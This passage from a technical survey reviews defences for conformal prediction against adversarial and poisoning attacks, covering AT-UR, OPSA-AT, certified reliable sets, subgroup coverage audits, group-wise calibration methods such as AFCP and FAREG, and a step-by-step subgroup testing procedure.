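The second change, Beta weighting, multiplies the loss on each training image by a weight that depends on the rank of the true label. The weight is one plus the density of a Beta distribution. With 100 classes and Beta parameters of 1.1 and 5, the weight is 1.0 when the true label ranks first, 4.8 when it ranks second, 4.3 when it ranks eleventh and 1.4 when it ranks fifty-first. Training concentrates on images where the true label is near the top but not first. Liu and colleagues think images with a very low-ranked true label are probably hopeless. On CIFAR-100, their model still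 got about 55% of attacked training images wrong after 60 rounds of training, so improving the true label's rank can matter even if the label never reaches first place.

They also connect the weighted loss to set size in three steps:

1. The expected set size is at most K(1−α) plus an average of the true label's rank, which includes only ranks up to a cut-off.
2. They assume that the average loss grows at least in proportion to the rank, and that low ranks become rare quickly enough. Measurements on a CIFAR-100 model fit both assumptions.
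3. Each rank's contribution to the average is then at most a constant times its Beta weight times the average loss at that rank. Adding these up gives the weighted loss.

Lowering the weighted loss therefore lowers an upper bound on set size. But the published theorem omits the term K(1−α), where K is the number of classes, because training can't change it. With 100 classes and α = 0.1, that term adds 90 labels to the bound. A bound above 90 can't rule out an increase from 20 labels to 30, so the theorem helps explain the choice of weights but is not a useful certificate of set size.

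The table shows average set sizes under 100-step PGD.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard adversarial | 3.10 | 23.8 | 43.2 | 37.4 |
| with entropy penalty | 3.05 | 22.1 | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| with Beta weighting | 3.11 | 22.6 | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| with both | 3.10 | 22.5 | 36.2 | 33.1 |

AT-UR made almost no difference to set size on CIFAR-10. The largest reduction was 18%, from Beta weighting on Caltech-256. On CIFAR-100, the reductions were one or two labels, and the standard deviation between runs was about one label. The method also reduced set size on clean images, where Beta weighting cut the average Caltech-256 set from 13.9 labels to 9.8.

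Two further tests support the explanation. Giving the most weight to the hardest images, instead of the promising ones, enlarged the sets to 27.2 labels on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing, which raises entropy, enlarged the sets to 46.4 labels on Caltech-256.

Beta weighting alone did not help against attacks stronger than those used in training. Liu and colleagues trained at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and also tested on Caltech-256 at 12/255 and 16/255. Beta weighting gave sets of 79.8 and 142.2 labels, compared with 78.8 and 136.9 for standard training. Combining it with the entropy penalty gave 74.4 and 131.6, so including the penalty is the safer choice if the attacker's budget is uncertain.

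These changes usually reduce accuracy, sometimes by a lot. On Caltech-256, Beta weighting lowered accuracy under attack by about two points. Adding the entropy penalty to TRADES reduced set size from 44.8 labels to 38.8 but lowered clean accuracy from 70% to 57%.

### OPSA-AT: training with a threshold

AT-UR doesn't use a conformal threshold during training. OPSA-AT, the defence that Bao and colleagues propose alongside their attack, computes a new threshold for every batch:

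1. Randomly split the batch into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Perturb the training images with OPSA.
3. Compute the threshold τ from the model's outputs for the true labels in the calibration part.
4. Measure the loss on the perturbed images at this threshold and update the model's weights.

The loss has a classification part and a size part, both computed from each label's soft membership of the set, which is its sigmoid term in the soft set size. The classification part, which training should maximize, is the true label's membership minus the total membership of the wrong labels. The size part, which training should make small, is the total membership of all labels multiplied by a weight λ.

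The published formula adds the two parts and minimises the sum, which would push true labels out of the sets. The surrounding text makes clear that the classification part needs a minus sign. With that correction, the loss simplifies to

(1 + λ) · (total membership of the wrong labels) − (1 − λ) · (membership of the true label).

Training therefore penalises every wrong label in the set and rewards including the true one. The weight λ must be below 1, because otherwise training doesn't reward keeping the true label.

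A threshold computed from a small batch is noisy. Bao and colleagues recommend 5 to 10 examples per class, or 500 to 1,000 for CIFAR-100, but their hardware limited them to batches of 200. The table gives average set sizes with α = 0.1 and ten-step attacks.

| Dataset | Test images | TRADES | MART | OPSA-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | clean | 1.51 | 1.29 | 1.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 3.96 | 5.19 | 3.24 |
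| CIFAR-10 | OPSA | 4.02 | 5.40 | 3.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | clean | 8.81 | 8.65 | 8.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 32.05 | 35.17 | 33.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | OPSA | 32.30 | 35.38 | 32.07 |
| mini-ImageNet | clean | 10.91 | 11.30 | 17.02 |
| mini-ImageNet | PGD | 43.19 | 30.49 | 27.41 |
| mini-ImageNet | OPSA | 44.12 | 30.84 | 27.55 |

On CIFAR-10, OPSA-AT gave the smallest sets in all three tests and had the highest accuracy, with 89% on clean images compared with 78% for TRADES. But PGD enlarged OPSA-AT's sets more than OPSA did, so a defender who tested only with OPSA, the attack used in training, would have underestimated the damage.

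On CIFAR-100, TRADES gave slightly smaller sets under PGD, and OPSA-AT's lead of 0.23 labels under OPSA is well within the variation between repeated runs. On mini-ImageNet, OPSA-AT gave the smallest sets under PGD and OPSA, but its sets on clean data were about 50% larger than those of TRADES and MART. OPSA-AT also takes longer to train, with 100 batches on CIFAR-10 taking 1,642 seconds, compared with 321 for TRADES.

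The experiments don't separate the effects of the loss and the OPSA images, because no model was trained with this loss on ordinary PGD images. The loss probably matters more, since OPSA and PGD had nearly the same effect on most other models. Replacing the exact threshold with a smooth approximation enlarged the sets under OPSA from 3.11 to 3.37 labels on CIFAR-10, so the exact threshold accounts for only part of the improvement.

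The results for both AT-UR and OPSA-AT come from attacked calibration data, so a team that calibrates on clean images should measure set size again with its own threshold.

### Defending against a list of attacks

*Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2024) combines several defences. According to Bao and colleagues, the method trains a separate model against each type of attack and merges the models with "maximum" and "minimum" classifiers.

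Game theory can help a defender choose between models. Suppose model A returns 2 labels under one attack and 6 under another, while model B returns 5 and 3. If the defender uses A for a random third of inputs and B for the rest, the average set has 4 labels under either attack. But the defender needs a list of attacks and the set sizes they cause, and an attack missing from the list could produce 8 labels with both models. Bao and colleagues criticise earlier training defences for depending on specific attacks, but OPSA-AT also trains on a single attack at a single budget.

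### Reliable prediction sets

Scholten and Günnemann prove separate limits on adding and removing labels. Their attacker may insert examples, delete examples or flip labels, up to a fixed number of times in the training data and in the calibration data. Altering an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, but the alteration can be as large as the attacker likes. They call the prediction set for a particular input

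- **coverage reliable** if no such attacker can remove a label from it;
- **size reliable** if no such attacker can add a label to it;
- **robust** if both are true.

These definitions compare the prediction set with the one the system would have produced from clean data. They don't depend on the true label, so a set that omits it can still be coverage reliable. An empty set is always coverage reliable because it has no labels to remove.

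To limit the effect of poisoned calibration data, the defender divides the calibration examples into parts, computes a threshold from each part, and builds one prediction set per threshold. A label enters the final set if it appears in enough of these sets. With 22 parts and α = 0.1, the binomial rule that Scholten and Günnemann use requires it to appear in at least 18. Each insertion, deletion or flipped label affects one part, so it changes at most one of the 22 sets. A label that appears in all 22 therefore stays in the final set after any four changes, while a label that appears in none stays out even after 17, provided that the parts remain large enough, so the guarantee is stronger against adding labels to the final set than against removing them.

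On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 calibration images split into 22 parts, the average set held 0.94 labels and coverage was 90.2%. More than 93% of the sets were coverage reliable against four changes, and more than 87% were size reliable against 15 changes. Since the average was below one label, at least 6% of the sets must have been empty, and empty sets automatically count as coverage reliable.

The vote may not be necessary, so it makes sense to try a simple count first. With one threshold and 1,000 calibration examples, 15 changes move q by at most 15 ranks, and about 1.5% of true labels score between the old threshold and the highest possible new one. If wrong labels are also rare in that range, a defender could certify more than 87% of the sets as size reliable without dividing the data.

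The proof that the vote preserves coverage also wrongly assumes that the votes for the true label are independent. All 22 sets are for the same test input, and when that input is hard, many of them tend to miss the true label at once. Measured coverage was on target in the experiment, where each part had about 45 examples, but with only nine per part, true coverage would be about 84% instead of 90%. A defender should therefore check clean coverage after choosing the number of parts.

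To protect against changes to the training data, the defender splits it into parts and trains a separate classifier on each. A hash of each image, such as the sum of its pixel values, determines which part it goes in, so inserting or deleting an image doesn't move any others. A label's score depends on how many classifiers vote for it. With 100 classifiers, four insertions or deletions can alter at most four votes.

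Training poison is harder to certify against because the same classifiers score the calibration examples, so the attacker can move the threshold and the test scores together. A set is size reliable only if every label outside it, even at its highest possible score, would still fail the loosest threshold the attacker could cause. It is coverage reliable only if every label inside it, even at its lowest possible score, would still pass the strictest threshold. Training must also be fully repeatable, with fixed random seeds and separate image normalisation for each part of the training data. Otherwise one poisoned image could affect every classifier.

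With 100 classifiers on CIFAR-10, more than 34% of the sets were coverage reliable against four changes to the training data. Scholten and Günnemann describe the guarantee against added labels as weaker in this setting. When the attacker could make three changes to the training data and three to the calibration data, more than 31% were coverage reliable.

These limits are far smaller than the attacks described earlier. Li and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training data, which is 1,000 images in the full CIFAR-10 training set. Under a limit of four changes, an attacker can alter only two images.

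Protecting the training data also makes clean sets larger, because each classifier learns from fewer examples. On CIFAR-10, the average set grew from less than one label to 3.18. On CIFAR-100, classifiers trained on a tenth of the data were right about 30% of the time, compared with at least 70% for one trained on all of it. Splitting the data into 100 parts gave sets of 43 labels. Starting from classifiers pretrained on ImageNet reduced this to 18, but the guarantee then covers only the data used for fine-tuning. Total training time hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, 100 small runs took 2.4 hours in total and one full run took 2.6 hours. But the system has to run all 100 classifiers on every new input.

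### Can the same guarantee cover perturbed test inputs?

Scholten and Günnemann's guarantees for reliable prediction sets cover only poisoning, although Qian and Xing describe the sets as robust to attacks at test time. The proof of these guarantees relies on each change affecting just one part of the data. But a perturbed test image goes to every classifier, so it can change all 100 votes.

RSCP+, CAS, VRCP and RCP1 certify only coverage. The conservative and restrictive sets from Massena and colleagues come closer to Scholten and Günnemann's guarantees. If the conservative set equals the clean set, no attack within the budget can add a label, so the clean set is size reliable. If the restrictive set equals the clean set, no attack within the budget can remove a label, so the clean set is coverage reliable.

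By these definitions, the clean set {A} in the earlier four-label example is size reliable with the original threshold but can't be certified as coverage reliable. With the corrected threshold, the reverse is true.

A defender can compute both properties for a sample of clean inputs and report how many sets have each one. This measures a system's existing protection but doesn't increase it. Adversarial training might increase it if it moves labels further from the threshold, but the experiments with AT-UR and OPSA-AT didn't measure certified sizes.

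### Choosing a defence

The choice of defense depends first on which data the attacker can change. If it is calibration data, the defender can calculate how far the threshold could move, and use the majority vote if too many sets remain uncertified. For training data, partitioning is practical only with few classes and very few suspect examples. Otherwise, it is more realistic to check the data and compare models trained on separate sources. For test inputs, adversarial training is the first defense to try, and AT-UR and OPSA-AT are worth comparing with TRADES on the defender's own data.

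Experiments may be enough, without a proof, if the concern is the average workload that large sets create for reviewers. If one altered set could cause serious harm, the defender needs a proven guarantee for individual inputs, which an average size measured under known attacks can't provide.

Finally, the defender should decide how much larger the sets may become without an attack. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, the average clean set held 2.4 labels with ordinary training, 6.2 with standard adversarial training and 5.2 with Beta weighting. If users can't work with sets of about five labels, none of these adversarially trained models is suitable, however well it performs under attack.

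## Testing and protecting coverage for subgroups

A system can meet its overall coverage target while covering one group of people far less often. Suppose the target is 90%, a tenth of inputs come from one group, and the prediction sets contain the true label for 45% of that group's inputs and 95% of the rest. Overall coverage is then 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 95% = 90%.

The larger a group is, the less its coverage can fall while overall coverage holds. If overall coverage is 1 − α, a group that makes up a share π of the population has coverage of at least 1 − α/π. With α = 0.1, coverage can't fall below 80% for a group that makes up half the population, or below 50% for one that makes up a fifth. For a group that makes up a tenth or less, it can fall to zero.

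A loss of coverage in one subpopulation is a failure of conditional validity, meaning coverage within a given group. Li and colleagues describe it as an example of manipulated efficiency, but efficiency refers to set size, and the failed group's sets could have one label each or five. Testers should distinguish the two, because a check on set size can miss a group whose sets are the usual size but omit the true label. The standard repair restores a group's coverage by enlarging its sets, which reduces efficiency.

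### Two ways to attack one group

The first way is to run an ordinary coverage attack on the test inputs of one group only. Overall coverage then falls by the group's share of inputs times its loss of coverage. If the group supplies 2% of inputs and its coverage drops from 90% to 30%, overall coverage drops by 1.2 points. With 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 test inputs, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the attack would not show in overall coverage. It would show in the group's own coverage, because about 6 of its 20 test inputs would be covered instead of 18.

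A certificate for overall coverage doesn't rule this out, because all the misses it permits may fall in one group. Hu and Su's peer-pressure attack roughly halved coverage among questions near the threshold, which shows that damage can be concentrated. However, that group was defined by the model's confidence, not by a personal trait.

The second way is to poison the training data so that the model fits one group badly, for example by swapping labels on that group's examples. If the calibration and test data stay clean, overall coverage holds. But the group's true labels get high scores, so calibration raises q until the prediction sets include 90% of all true labels. Most of the true labels that raising q adds belong to people outside the group. In the example, their coverage could rise from 90% to 95% while the group's falls from 90% to 45%. The limit of 1 − α/π applies to this attack,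 but not to perturbed test inputs, which can also lower overall coverage.

Little published evidence shows how well such poisoning works. Li and colleagues say their attack can also cause unequal coverage between groups, but their conference paper gives no numbers and leaves those experiments to a full version. The attack they measured changes the set sizes of chosen targets and tries to keep the true label in each set, which this attacker would not want. However, they say the method extends easily to removing specific labels, whether right or wrong.

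Even with that change, the attack is harder because the poison has to affect group members the attacker has never seen, not only a list of chosen targets. A group that shares features the model can detect, such as scans from one type of machine, would probably be easier to single out than a group scattered across the data.

### Groups fail without an attacker

Low coverage in one group is weak evidence of an attack, because it also happens on clean data. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, published in August 2026, Zhong, Wang and colleagues audited Alzheimer's forecasts using data on 400 people from ADNI and 658 from OASIS-3, two long-running studies. Two models predicted each person's biomarkers and test scores one, two and four years ahead, with a range for every value. A visit counted as covered only if all the true values fell within their ranges.

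The audit included nine attributes, among them age, race, genetic risk and severity of dementia. Before looking at coverage, Zhong and colleagues named the highest-risk group for each attribute, except for sex, where they chose men by convention. With two models and two coverage targets, this gave 68 combinations. In 57 of them, the named group was under-covered while overall coverage met its target.

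The paper's abstract attributes all 57 failures to the usual single threshold for everyone, which doesn't fit the results reported later in the paper. There, the single threshold under-covered 44% of the high-risk groups, and a separate threshold for each group under-covered 71%. The 57 failures are probably the combinations in which at least one of the two methods under-covered.

A single threshold covers a group too rarely when that group has more large errors than the population as a whole. With a 90% target, one model covered 82.5% of ADNI visits by people with CDR-SB dementia scores above 4, and 85.4% of visits by people aged 80 or over. Coverage for groups defined by clinical risk was 6.1 percentage points below target on average. Coverage for demographic groups was on target on average, but it was about 5 points short for the oldest people and up to 9 points short for those with the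 least education.

The individual figures are uncertain. The CDR-SB group had only 40 visits, so chance alone gives its coverage a standard deviation of nearly 5 points. The pattern across many groups is better evidence. For clinical groups, the average shortfall has a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 8.9 points.

A tester who suspects poisoning therefore needs baseline coverage for each group, measured on models trained on trusted data. Coverage of 82% might be normal for a group that is hard to predict, but a drop from 92% to 82% after a new batch of training data needs an explanation.

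### Calibrating each group separately

The usual remedy is to give each group its own threshold. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, call the goal equalized coverage:

P( Y ∈ C(X) | group = a ) ≥ 1 − α for every group a.

The defender can still train one model on everybody and change only the calibration, setting the threshold for group a from that group's calibration examples. This is also called Mondrian calibration. The proof is the usual one applied within the group, so it requires the group's calibration and test examples to be exchangeable.

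Romano and colleagues tested separate thresholds for each group on a survey of 15,656 people, predicting how much medical care each person used. With one threshold for everyone, coverage was 92.0% for non-white people and 87.1% for white people. Separate thresholds brought these to 90.4% and 90.2%. A better score, for which the model predicted a range directly instead of an average with a fixed margin around it, closed most of the gap with a single threshold. Coverage was then 90.5% and 89.4%, respectively, but without a guarantee for either group.

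Separate thresholds also change the effect of poisoned training data. If poisoning makes the model fit one group badly but that group's calibration data are clean, the group's threshold rises to bring its coverage back to 90%. The attack then makes the group's prediction sets larger instead of making them miss the true label more often.

Calibrating each group separately leaves fewer calibration examples per group. With 50 examples and α = 0.1, a group's coverage follows a Beta(46, 5) distribution, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. About one group in nine would have true coverage below 85%. With ten such groups, the chance that at least one falls below 85% is about 70%.

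Very small groups have a worse problem, because a finite threshold needs at least nine examples for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%. With fewer, the threshold is infinite, which Zhong and colleagues consider useless to a doctor. They use the group's largest score instead, which gives coverage of n/(n+1) for a group of n examples, or 83% with five and 50% with one. This explains why separate thresholds did so badly in the audit, where they covered only 58% of ADNI visits by people with two copies of the risk gene APOE4, against a target of 95%.

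Zhong and colleagues repair this in two steps. First, they train ten models on different parts of the data, score each person with a model that didn't train on that person, and pool the scores. This raises the typical group from about 17 calibration visits to 78. Second, they keep each group's threshold at or above the threshold for the whole population. For people with high CDR-SB scores and a 95% target, coverage rose from 72.5% to 95.0%, with ranges about 1.6 times as wide as those from a single pooled threshold. However, pooling the scores weakens the guarantee. For a 90% target, the proof guarantees only about 80% coverage overall.

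Small calibration sets are also easier to tamper with. Suppose an attacker replaces the five highest of a group's 50 calibration scores with very low ones. The threshold drops by five ranks, and the group's coverage falls from 90% to about 80%. If the group makes up 5% of the population, overall coverage falls by only half a percentage point. The population-wide minimum that Zhong and colleagues use would limit this attack by keeping the group's threshold from falling below the population's, but it would not protect a group that needs a higher threshold than the rest.

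### Overlapping and unnamed groups

A defender might want to guarantee at least 90% coverage for every individual, meaning for every exact combination of features. Zhou and Sesia (2024), in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, explain that no method can guarantee this in general without further assumptions about the data. With continuous features, no calibration example matches a new patient exactly, so the data can't show how often the prediction sets would omit the correct label for people exactly like her.

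Combining a few attributes can also produce groups with few calibration examples and low coverage. Five attributes with four values each define 1,024 groups, so even 10,000 calibration examples would leave an average of fewer than ten per group. In the Alzheimer's audit, a single threshold had its lowest coverage on groups defined by two attributes. With a 90% target, it covered 64% of visits by APOE4 carriers with high CDR-SB scores.

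One approach guarantees coverage for many overlapping groups at once without splitting the data between them. Bastani and colleagues (2022) do this for a sequence of examples that an adversary may choose, adjusting the thresholds as the true labels arrive.

Another approach is to look for the groups that need help. Zhou and Sesia's method, AFCP, does this for each new input:

1. Assume one of the possible labels is correct, and add the input with that label to the calibration data.
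2. Leave out each example in turn, build its set from the rest, and record whether the set misses.
3. Find the attribute whose worst-off group has the highest miss rate. If the rate is significantly above α, calibrate on the new input's own group for that attribute.
4. Repeat for every possible label, and combine all the resulting sets with the ordinary one.

Using the same data to choose a group and calibrate on it would normally bias the result. Trying every possible label for the new input avoids this, because one trial uses the true label, and in that trial the method treats the new input exactly like the calibration examples.

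AFCP normally selects a single attribute, so it can miss a group such as "white women and Black men", whose low coverage doesn't show up when people are grouped by race or sex alone. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces FAREG, which trains a neural network to find such groups. FAREG looks for a group with low coverage that is larger than a chosen minimum size, then calibrates on several samples of that group and adds the resulting labels to the ordinary prediction set.

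On simulated diagnoses with a hidden group of this kind, FAREG was the only method to reach 90% coverage for the group at every sample size. A version of AFCP that could select two attributes reached it with 500 examples, but its sets were considerably larger.

Xu and colleagues state a theorem giving FAREG the same kind of guarantee as AFCP. But FAREG's network learns the groups from the same calibration examples that later set the thresholds, and the published algorithm doesn't try every label as AFCP does. A defender should therefore confirm the group's coverage on fresh data.

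They also offer testers a tool that draws 1,000 random quadratic functions of the features and, for each function, finds the range of values with the worst coverage. On simulated data with overall coverage of about 90%, the worst group containing at least a tenth of the inputs had 58% coverage. A search with linear functions found a group with 62% coverage. Any search this wide will find some low coverage by chance, so the tester should find the group on one half of the test data and measure its coverage on the other half.

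### What holds when inputs are perturbed

Most of these remedies assume clean test inputs. The table assumes that the attacker can't change anyone's recorded group.

| Method | Poisoned training data, clean calibration data | Perturbed test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold per group | coverage holds in each group, but sets may grow | no guarantee |
| AFCP and FAREG | coverage holds for the selected groups, according to their theorems | no guarantee |
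| Bastani and colleagues' method | coverage holds over a long sequence | coverage holds over a long sequence, if true labels keep arriving |
| One threshold per group, with a robust correction | coverage holds in each group | coverage holds in each group within the budget ε |

The table omits the pooled method from the Alzheimer's audit because that method uses the same people for training and calibration, so poisoned data would affect both.

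The last row is deduced from the proofs, not from experiments. Robust methods raise the threshold by the largest amount an attack can raise a score. That limit applies to every input in every group, so a defender can calibrate each group separately and then raise its threshold by that amount. RCP1, which uses one noisy copy per input, also works for separate groups if the defender calibrates each one for the higher clean target.

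This requires more calibration data from each group. To guarantee 90% coverage under attack with ε/σ = 0.5, RCP1 must target 96.3% coverage on clean data, so each group needs at least 26 calibration examples instead of the nine needed for a 90% target. With ε/σ = 1, each group needs at least 88.

Separate thresholds also let an attacker target the patient's recorded group. If group A has a threshold of .80 and group B has one of .60, changing the record from A to B can remove the true label from the prediction set without changing the scan. A limit on pixel changes doesn't prevent this, so the group should come from a source the attacker can't edit.

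Bastani and colleagues' guarantee is the only one in the table that allows perturbed inputs without limiting the size of the perturbation, but it holds only on average over time. An attacker can still make the sets miss the true label on the inputs that matter most, as long as enough other sets contain theirs. The method also needs the true labels, which in medicine may take months or years to arrive.

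### Equal coverage can mean unequal sets

When one group is harder to predict, equal coverage requires larger sets for that group. In the medical survey, a single threshold with a fixed margin gave everyone a range of length 2.91 on a logarithmic scale. A separate threshold for each group changed the length to 2.74 for non-white people and 3.15 for white people. Romano and colleagues argue that this difference is useful because it shows decision-makers where the model is weaker and may prompt them to collect better data.

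Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested what happens when people use prediction sets to make decisions. They ran randomized trials on three tasks and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants saw no sets, while others saw sets calibrated with one threshold, calibrated separately for each group, or produced by a method that fixes the average size.

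The researchers measured how much the sets improved people's accuracy on each group in the data, compared with no help. They defined disparate impact as the largest difference in improvement between any two groups. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 80% on one group and from 60% to 63% on another, the disparate impact is 7 points.

Prediction sets helped people more with some groups than with others, and the difference was larger with separate thresholds that equalized coverage than with a single threshold. This is probably because people's accuracy depends more on set size than on coverage. Separate thresholds enlarge the sets for the hard group and shrink them for the easy one, so the gain is largest for the group on which the model was already more accurate.

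Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set size across groups rather than coverage. But with a fixed model and score, shrinking the sets for a group that is harder to classify removes true labels along with wrong ones. A defender who is worried about missed diagnoses in that group may reasonably prefer larger sets.

These trials are also relevant to poisoning. Separate thresholds keep coverage at 90% for a group that an attacker has made hard to predict, but they do this by making the group's sets larger. If larger sets make people less accurate, the attacker still makes decisions about that group worse, and coverage checks won't detect it. Testers should therefore record both coverage and set size for each group.

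Comparing average set sizes between groups can mislead. Suppose a system predicts people's occupations. Prediction sets for women average 2.0 labels in an occupation that is easy to predict and 5.0 in one that is hard, while men's average 1.8 and 4.8. If 80% of the women but only 20% of the men work in the easy occupation, the overall averages are 2.6 labels for women and 4.2 for men. Women appear to get smaller sets, although theirs are larger in both occupations.

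Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure this effect by reweighting the two groups to have a similar mix of inputs. On one US census task with 2014 data, reweighting reduced the number of strong contradictions between the overall comparison and the comparisons within education levels from 94 to 1. A tester could therefore mistake a change in who uses the system for an attack on one group's set size.

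Coverage can also differ inside a group that meets its target. In October 2026, Gao and colleagues published Tilted Mondrian, which reduces such differences without retraining the model. On separate data, it measures coverage for each combination of sex and occupation, such as female surgeons. Within each occupation, it raises the scores of the better-covered sex and lowers those of the other. It accepts a change only if no better-covered combination loses more than one point of coverage. Finally, it holds the scores fixed and calibrates each sex separately on clean data.

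The table shows the largest coverage gap between groups within any one category, in percentage points.

| Task | Groups | Categories | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a short biography | sex | occupation | 16.1 | 9.0 |
| Occupation from census data | sex | education | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Income from census data | race | education | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Activity from a time-use survey | sex | employment | 1.0 | 1.3 |

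Average set size barely changed. The method helped where the gaps were large and made a very small gap slightly worse. A second version, which targets differences in set size, lowered the largest gap from 0.18 to 0.14 labels on the census occupation task but had almost no effect on the biographies or the time-use survey. The proof assumes exchangeable data and covers each sex or race as a whole, but not combinations of sex and race.

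Any such adjustment is limited because a group's coverage is the average over its members. Suppose women are under-covered among surgeons, who make up 5% of the women, and better covered than men in occupations with 60% of the women. If each better-covered combination may lose one point, the gap among surgeons can shrink by at most 1 + 60/5 = 13 points. One point comes from lowering coverage for male surgeons, and the other 12 come from lowering it for women in those other occupations. The possible gain is smaller for a large category because fewer of the group's members are outside it.

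### Running a subgroup test

The subgroup test adds these steps to the tests of coverage and set size:

1. List the groups before looking at any results. Include overlaps, and groups for whom a missed label would do the most harm.
2. Measure each group's coverage and average set size on clean inputs, and report the number of inputs behind each figure.
3. Attack one group at a time with the thresholds fixed. Record the coverage of that group, of everyone else and of the whole population.
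4. Repeat step 3 with an attack that enlarges the sets.
5. Compare models trained on separate sources, as in the test for poisoned training data, but group by group.
6. Search for unnamed groups on half of the test data, and check them on the other half.

Random test samples often contain too few people from small groups, so the tester should collect extra examples from those groups. If a group's true coverage is 90%, its measured coverage on 100 test inputs has a standard deviation of 3 points from the test sample alone. That many inputs is enough to clearly detect the 45% coverage in the first example, but not to reliably distinguish 85% from 90%.

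Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If 20 separate groups each have true coverage of 90%, there is about a 37% chance that at least one group's measured coverage will be two or more standard deviations below that. A tester who finds low coverage in a group should repeat the measurement on new inputs from that group before looking for an attacker.
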